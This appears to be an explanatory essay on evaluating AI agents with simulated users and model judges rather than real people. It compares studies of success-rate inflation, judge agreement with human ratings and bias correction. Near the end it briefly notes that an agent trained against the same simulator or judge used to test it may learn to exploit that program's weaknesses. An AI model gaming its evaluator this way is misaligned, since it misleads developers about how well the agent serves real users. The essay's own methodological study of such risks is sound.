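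The researchers report a kappa of 0.81, which implies a chance agreement of under about 10%. That is low for a short list of labels, probably because they pooled tasks with different lists. With four equally common labels, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa about 0.77, which is still good. The small sample is a bigger limitation. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval for raw agreement runs from 70% to 92.5%. The labeling errors can also affect results, since in two of the seven disagreements the models' label led the scripted teammate to give way and the tested model to pass.

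### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user is more flexible than a script because a language model writes its messages. The model gets a goal and some facts, then talks to the agent as a customer might. Many tests of language-model agents now use simulated users, including several that measure whether an agent asks good questions.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely simulated users resemble people. The researchers gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The tasks come from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state.

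The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A developer using the most favourable simulator would therefore measure a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of about two fifths.

Simulators made the agent's work easier. A real customer might say only that they need help with a return, while a simulator would often supply a full name, email address and order number at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also complained less when things went wrong.

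Simulators can also underestimate how well an agent does with people. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is suitably demanding.

The best simulators came much closer on outcomes than the headline gap suggests. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by difficulty and averaged the gap in success rates between simulated and real users:

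calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) |*p*ₛᵢₘ(*b*) − *p*ₕᵤₘₐₙ(*b*)|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in group *b* and *N* is the total. Sorting by difficulty matters because a simulator that makes easy tasks too hard and hard tasks too easy could still have the right overall average. The error was 0.096 for GPT-4o, while separate groups of people differed from each other by 0.081. So GPT-4o was far too polite but led to roughly the right success rates.

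This makes it important to decide what a simulator is for. The researchers combine style, behaviour, outcomes and ratings into one index, on which people score 92.7 and the best simulator 76.0. But a developer who only wants to estimate success rates may not care about politeness, and one choosing between two agents may not mind inflated scores if both agents gain equally. The human part of the study used only one agent, so it can't show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly.

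Success rates also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the user. If two laboratories use different simulators, a gap of that size between their agents may be due entirely to the simulators.

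Better instructions don't easily fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator based on GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but on the 50 tasks they tried, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. More capable models don't reliably imitate people better either.

The people in this study were role-playing as customers, though, with no flight to catch and no money at stake. Real customers may be angrier and less patient, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

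### Checking for realism

Most developers can't hire 451 people to check a simulator, so some use another language model instead. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit in which a model judge reads the conversation and decides whether the simulated user's messages fit the user's goal, profile and knowledge. The realism score is the percentage of messages that fit.

Checking a simulated user's messages against its profile measures consistency rather than realism. A simulator that recites its order number, age and preferences in every message never contradicts its profile, but few people talk like that. Real people also change their minds and misremember facts, which the judge could count as errors.

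Lu and colleagues also had two annotators rate conversations from 1 to 3 for how human the user sounded and how well the user kept to the goal. The table gives the results for a customer-service agent on an education website. The three simulators could look things up through software tools, the web page, or both.

| Simulator | Consistent with goal, according to the judge | Kept to goal, according to people (1–3) | Sounded human, according to people (1–3) |
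|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 97.8% | 2.36 | 2.10 |
| Web page only | 99.7% | 2.16 | 2.18 |
| Both | 100% | 2.38 | 2.26 |

The judge found almost nothing wrong, while people placed all three simulators nearer to "somewhat human-like" than to a real user. The judge also rated the web-page simulator higher than the tools-only one for keeping to the goal, but people rated it lower. With only 50 conversations of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. Scores between 97.8% and 100% also do little to distinguish the simulators.

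The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with an average kappa of 0.45. They occasionally differed by one step but generally ranked conversations similarly. Because even careful people sometimes rate the same conversation differently, a model judge can't be expected to match individual ratings perfectly.

A blind test is more convincing. Four annotators read the users' messages from 300 conversations, 75 of them with real customers, and marked each user as a person, a bot or unclear. They mistook the simulator with both abilities for a person more often than the other two simulators. The test is a useful check of style, but a simulator could pass it and still be much more cooperative than a real customer.

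A simulator may not need to be perfectly realistic to find faults. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the shopping agent asks for an order number. The web-page simulator gives the number and other account details, and the agent completes the return. The simulator with both abilities gives only the number, and the agent wrongly concludes that the order doesn't exist. A developer can fix that fault whether or not the simulated customer sounded human, but to estimate how often it will happen after release, the developer needs to know how often real customers give only the number.

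### A model in place of the judge

The same sessions can test a model judge, because a person and a model can both rate each recording. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations between people and the agent, its ratings of the experience were too high. It rated the agent as more human-like than people did by 1.11 points, about 55% of the scale, and overstated how willing people would be to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so shifting all its ratings by the same amount wouldn't correct both errors.

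The program that checked the database agreed with people even less. Among the sessions it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, compared with about 67% of those it marked as successes. These figures give a kappa of about zero.

This shows that they measure different things, but not that the program is wrong. A customer sees only what the agent writes, and may leave satisfied if the agent says it has issued a refund but hasn't. The program may also reject a good solution because it differs from the one the program checks for, and the researchers acknowledge that this version of τ-bench has faulty tasks. Someone would have to examine the disagreements to find out how many are of each kind.

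### Predicting how professionals rated their work

In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) set a harder test for a model judge. They recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, lawyers and sound designers, as they worked with Claude on problems from their own jobs. Each person did two sessions of about an hour, for a total of 100 workflows with 508 steps. The professionals rated each step from 1 to 5 for their satisfaction with the collaboration and for the quality of the output. The researchers then tested whether models could predict both ratings from the video of a step.

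No model had a smaller average error than a program that rated every step 5, the most common rating. For satisfaction, the program was off by 0.682 points on average and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 0.685. For quality, the errors were 0.735 and 0.764.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the program than it seems. Always guessing 5 gives a small error because 55% of the satisfaction ratings were 5 and another 30% were 4, but it can't identify bad steps. A developer looking for problems would prefer a judge that rated worse steps lower, even if its error was larger.

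Most of the models couldn't predict people's satisfaction either. The rank correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.14 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini gave an average rating of 4.83 to steps that people had rated 1, and 4.95 to steps they had rated 5. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a correlation of 0.38, but the researchers could afford to run it on only 276 steps.

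Even a correlation of 0.38 is too weak to rely on for a single step. The judge might be more useful for comparing agents, since averaging over hundreds of steps would remove much of the noise. (The Playhouse correlations were between whole agents, so they had this advantage.) Averaging wouldn't help if the judge consistently favoured one agent's style.

Recordings don't show everything that determines a rating. A sound designer gave one step the lowest rating after waiting for Claude to analyse a video and getting a time-out, which a model could detect in the recording. But an architect gave a step 4 overall and only 2 for how smooth the interaction felt, and a viewer can't easily tell how much the lack of smoothness mattered to the architect. Asking other people to guess the ratings from the same videos would show how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

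What people do with an agent's work may be easier to detect than how they feel about it. Annotators marked 692 cases in which a professional adopted the agent's output unchanged (66%), modified it (19%) or rejected it (15%). The table shows how well three models identified these responses, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 did, averaged over the three types of response. A model that always answered "adopted" would score 0.27.

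| Model | Video includes the response | Video stops before the response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (fewer cases) | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 0.39 |

For evaluation, the first column matters more, because a judge can usually watch what happened next. The models clearly picked up some signal but still made many mistakes. Models that read only the chat were worse at spotting rejections, probably because much of the evidence was outside it. For example, one architect took a floor plan from Claude and rebuilt part of it in separate design software, which the chat didn't show.

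### When a judge only has to read

Judging is easier for a model when the answer is in the text. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) tested language-model agents on two group puzzles. In one, the group uses a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. In the other, the group has to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. With the cards U, S, 8 and 9 showing, the group should turn over U and 9. A good teammate should resist bad advice from a partner, such as a suggestion to turn over 8.

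In one version of the puzzles, the agents chose their positions from a fixed list, such as supporting or opposing a card, so a program could score them exactly. In the other, they talked freely, and a model judge worked out each agent's position from the conversation for scoring.

Nath and Krishnaswamy report that GPT-4o agreed closely with people on these puzzles. Close agreement on one task doesn't guarantee it on another, even when the judge mainly has to read what someone said. Predicting satisfaction, as in Hayati's study, is harder because the person may never have said how they felt.

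The two versions of the puzzles also allow a rough check of the judge without human raters. On the cards, six training methods ranked in the same order whether a program or the judge did the scoring. On the blocks, one method ranked fifth with the judge and second with the program. Judging errors could explain the difference, but the agents may also have behaved differently when they could talk.

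### The case for keeping people in the test

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test teams of people and AI much more often. Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone. Since developers improve what benchmarks measure, the authors expect these benchmarks to produce systems that replace people instead of helping them. Such tests also give little credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn.

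Someone could reject the part of this argument about what kind of AI society should want and still accept the rest. If people will use a system, its performance alone doesn't show how well they will do with it. The paper cites earlier work in which the most accurate AI wasn't the best teammate, because people struggled to predict when it would be right.

The paper also cites the 2021 Hanabi experiment as evidence of creative breakthroughs between people and AI. This example is less convincing, because the experiment mainly found that people disliked one of the agents. It does support testing with people, since games between agents would not have revealed the dislike.

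They suggest starting with real software problems and four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would also test people without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything. It may be hard to find people for the person-alone condition, because many developers in METR's second trial refused to work without AI.

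The usual argument for replacing people with programs is that people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Hayati and colleagues paid their 50 professionals at least $5,000 in total. Wu and colleagues' test, which used models as partners and judges, cost between $1.80 and $662 for each model setting, excluding the cost of those models. A laboratory that wants to compare twenty versions of an agent within a day can't use professionals for all of them.

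Kulveit and colleagues accept this and propose three levels of testing: cheap tests of the AI alone, then tests with simulated people to quickly improve how it collaborates, and finally tests with real participants for systems close to release. They would use simulated people only for screening, because they probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion, bias and the variety of real users.

The objection about inconsistency is weaker. Zhou and colleagues' human success rate has a standard error of only about 2 points, while the most favourable simulator overestimated that rate by 14 points. Running the simulator more times would not correct this overestimate. Programs also vary between runs. In Wu and colleagues' test, only 79% of cases had the same result all three times. Researchers can repeat a test with a simulated user only while they can still run the same model.

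### What a stand-in has to prove

A stand-in needs to be validated for the decision it will support. If researchers use it to choose between agents, it should rank several of them as people do, including some that are close in quality. If they use it to estimate failure rates, it should get the rates right on both easy and hard tasks. They should also check it on people and tasks that they didn't use to build it.

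The natural standard for a program that replaces a human judge is how well people agree with each other. If two people's ratings have a kappa of 0.45, a program that reaches 0.45 with each of them may be as good as a third person, but the same program is poor if the two people reach 0.9.

The check also has to be large enough. If the true agreement is about 80%, researchers need roughly 250 rated cases to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, and more if they want a separate figure for each type of task.

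With a model judge, people can rate a random sample of the same sessions, and researchers can use the differences to correct the rest:

corrected score = judge's average on all sessions + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the sample

Suppose a program judges 2,000 sessions with one agent and passes 78% of them. People also judge a random 200 of these sessions. In that sample, the program passes 77% and people pass 64%, a difference of 13 points, so the corrected score is 78 − 13 = 65%. This removes the program's overall bias for that agent. Each agent needs its own sample, because the program may overrate some agents more than others.

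How much the judge improves the estimate depends on how often it agrees with people. With the 200 human ratings alone, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. If the judge and people agree on 79% of sessions, adding the judge's ratings reduces it only to about 3.1. If they agree on 96%, it falls to about 1.7, which would otherwise take four times as many human ratings. A mediocre judge therefore saves little human work once its bias has been corrected.

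A simulated partner can't be corrected in this way, because a real person would have led the conversation somewhere else, so researchers have to run new sessions with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and a range of difficulty. Researchers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same with people.

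A successful check of a simulator or judge doesn't stay valid indefinitely. Updating the model behind a simulator can shift success rates by several points, as happened between the two versions of Claude Sonnet. New agents may also fail in ways the judge has not encountered, and DeepMind's program for detecting success in the Playhouse was far less accurate on new tasks than on familiar ones. If developers train an agent with the same simulator or judge they later use to test it, the agent may learn to exploit that program's weaknesses.

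The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were mostly English speakers in the United States, and customers elsewhere may explain themselves or complain differently. Users also change over time as they learn what information an agent needs. If customers start giving their order numbers in the first message, a simulator that once gave too much information could become realistic, and one built to imitate today's vaguer customers would make the agent look worse than it is.
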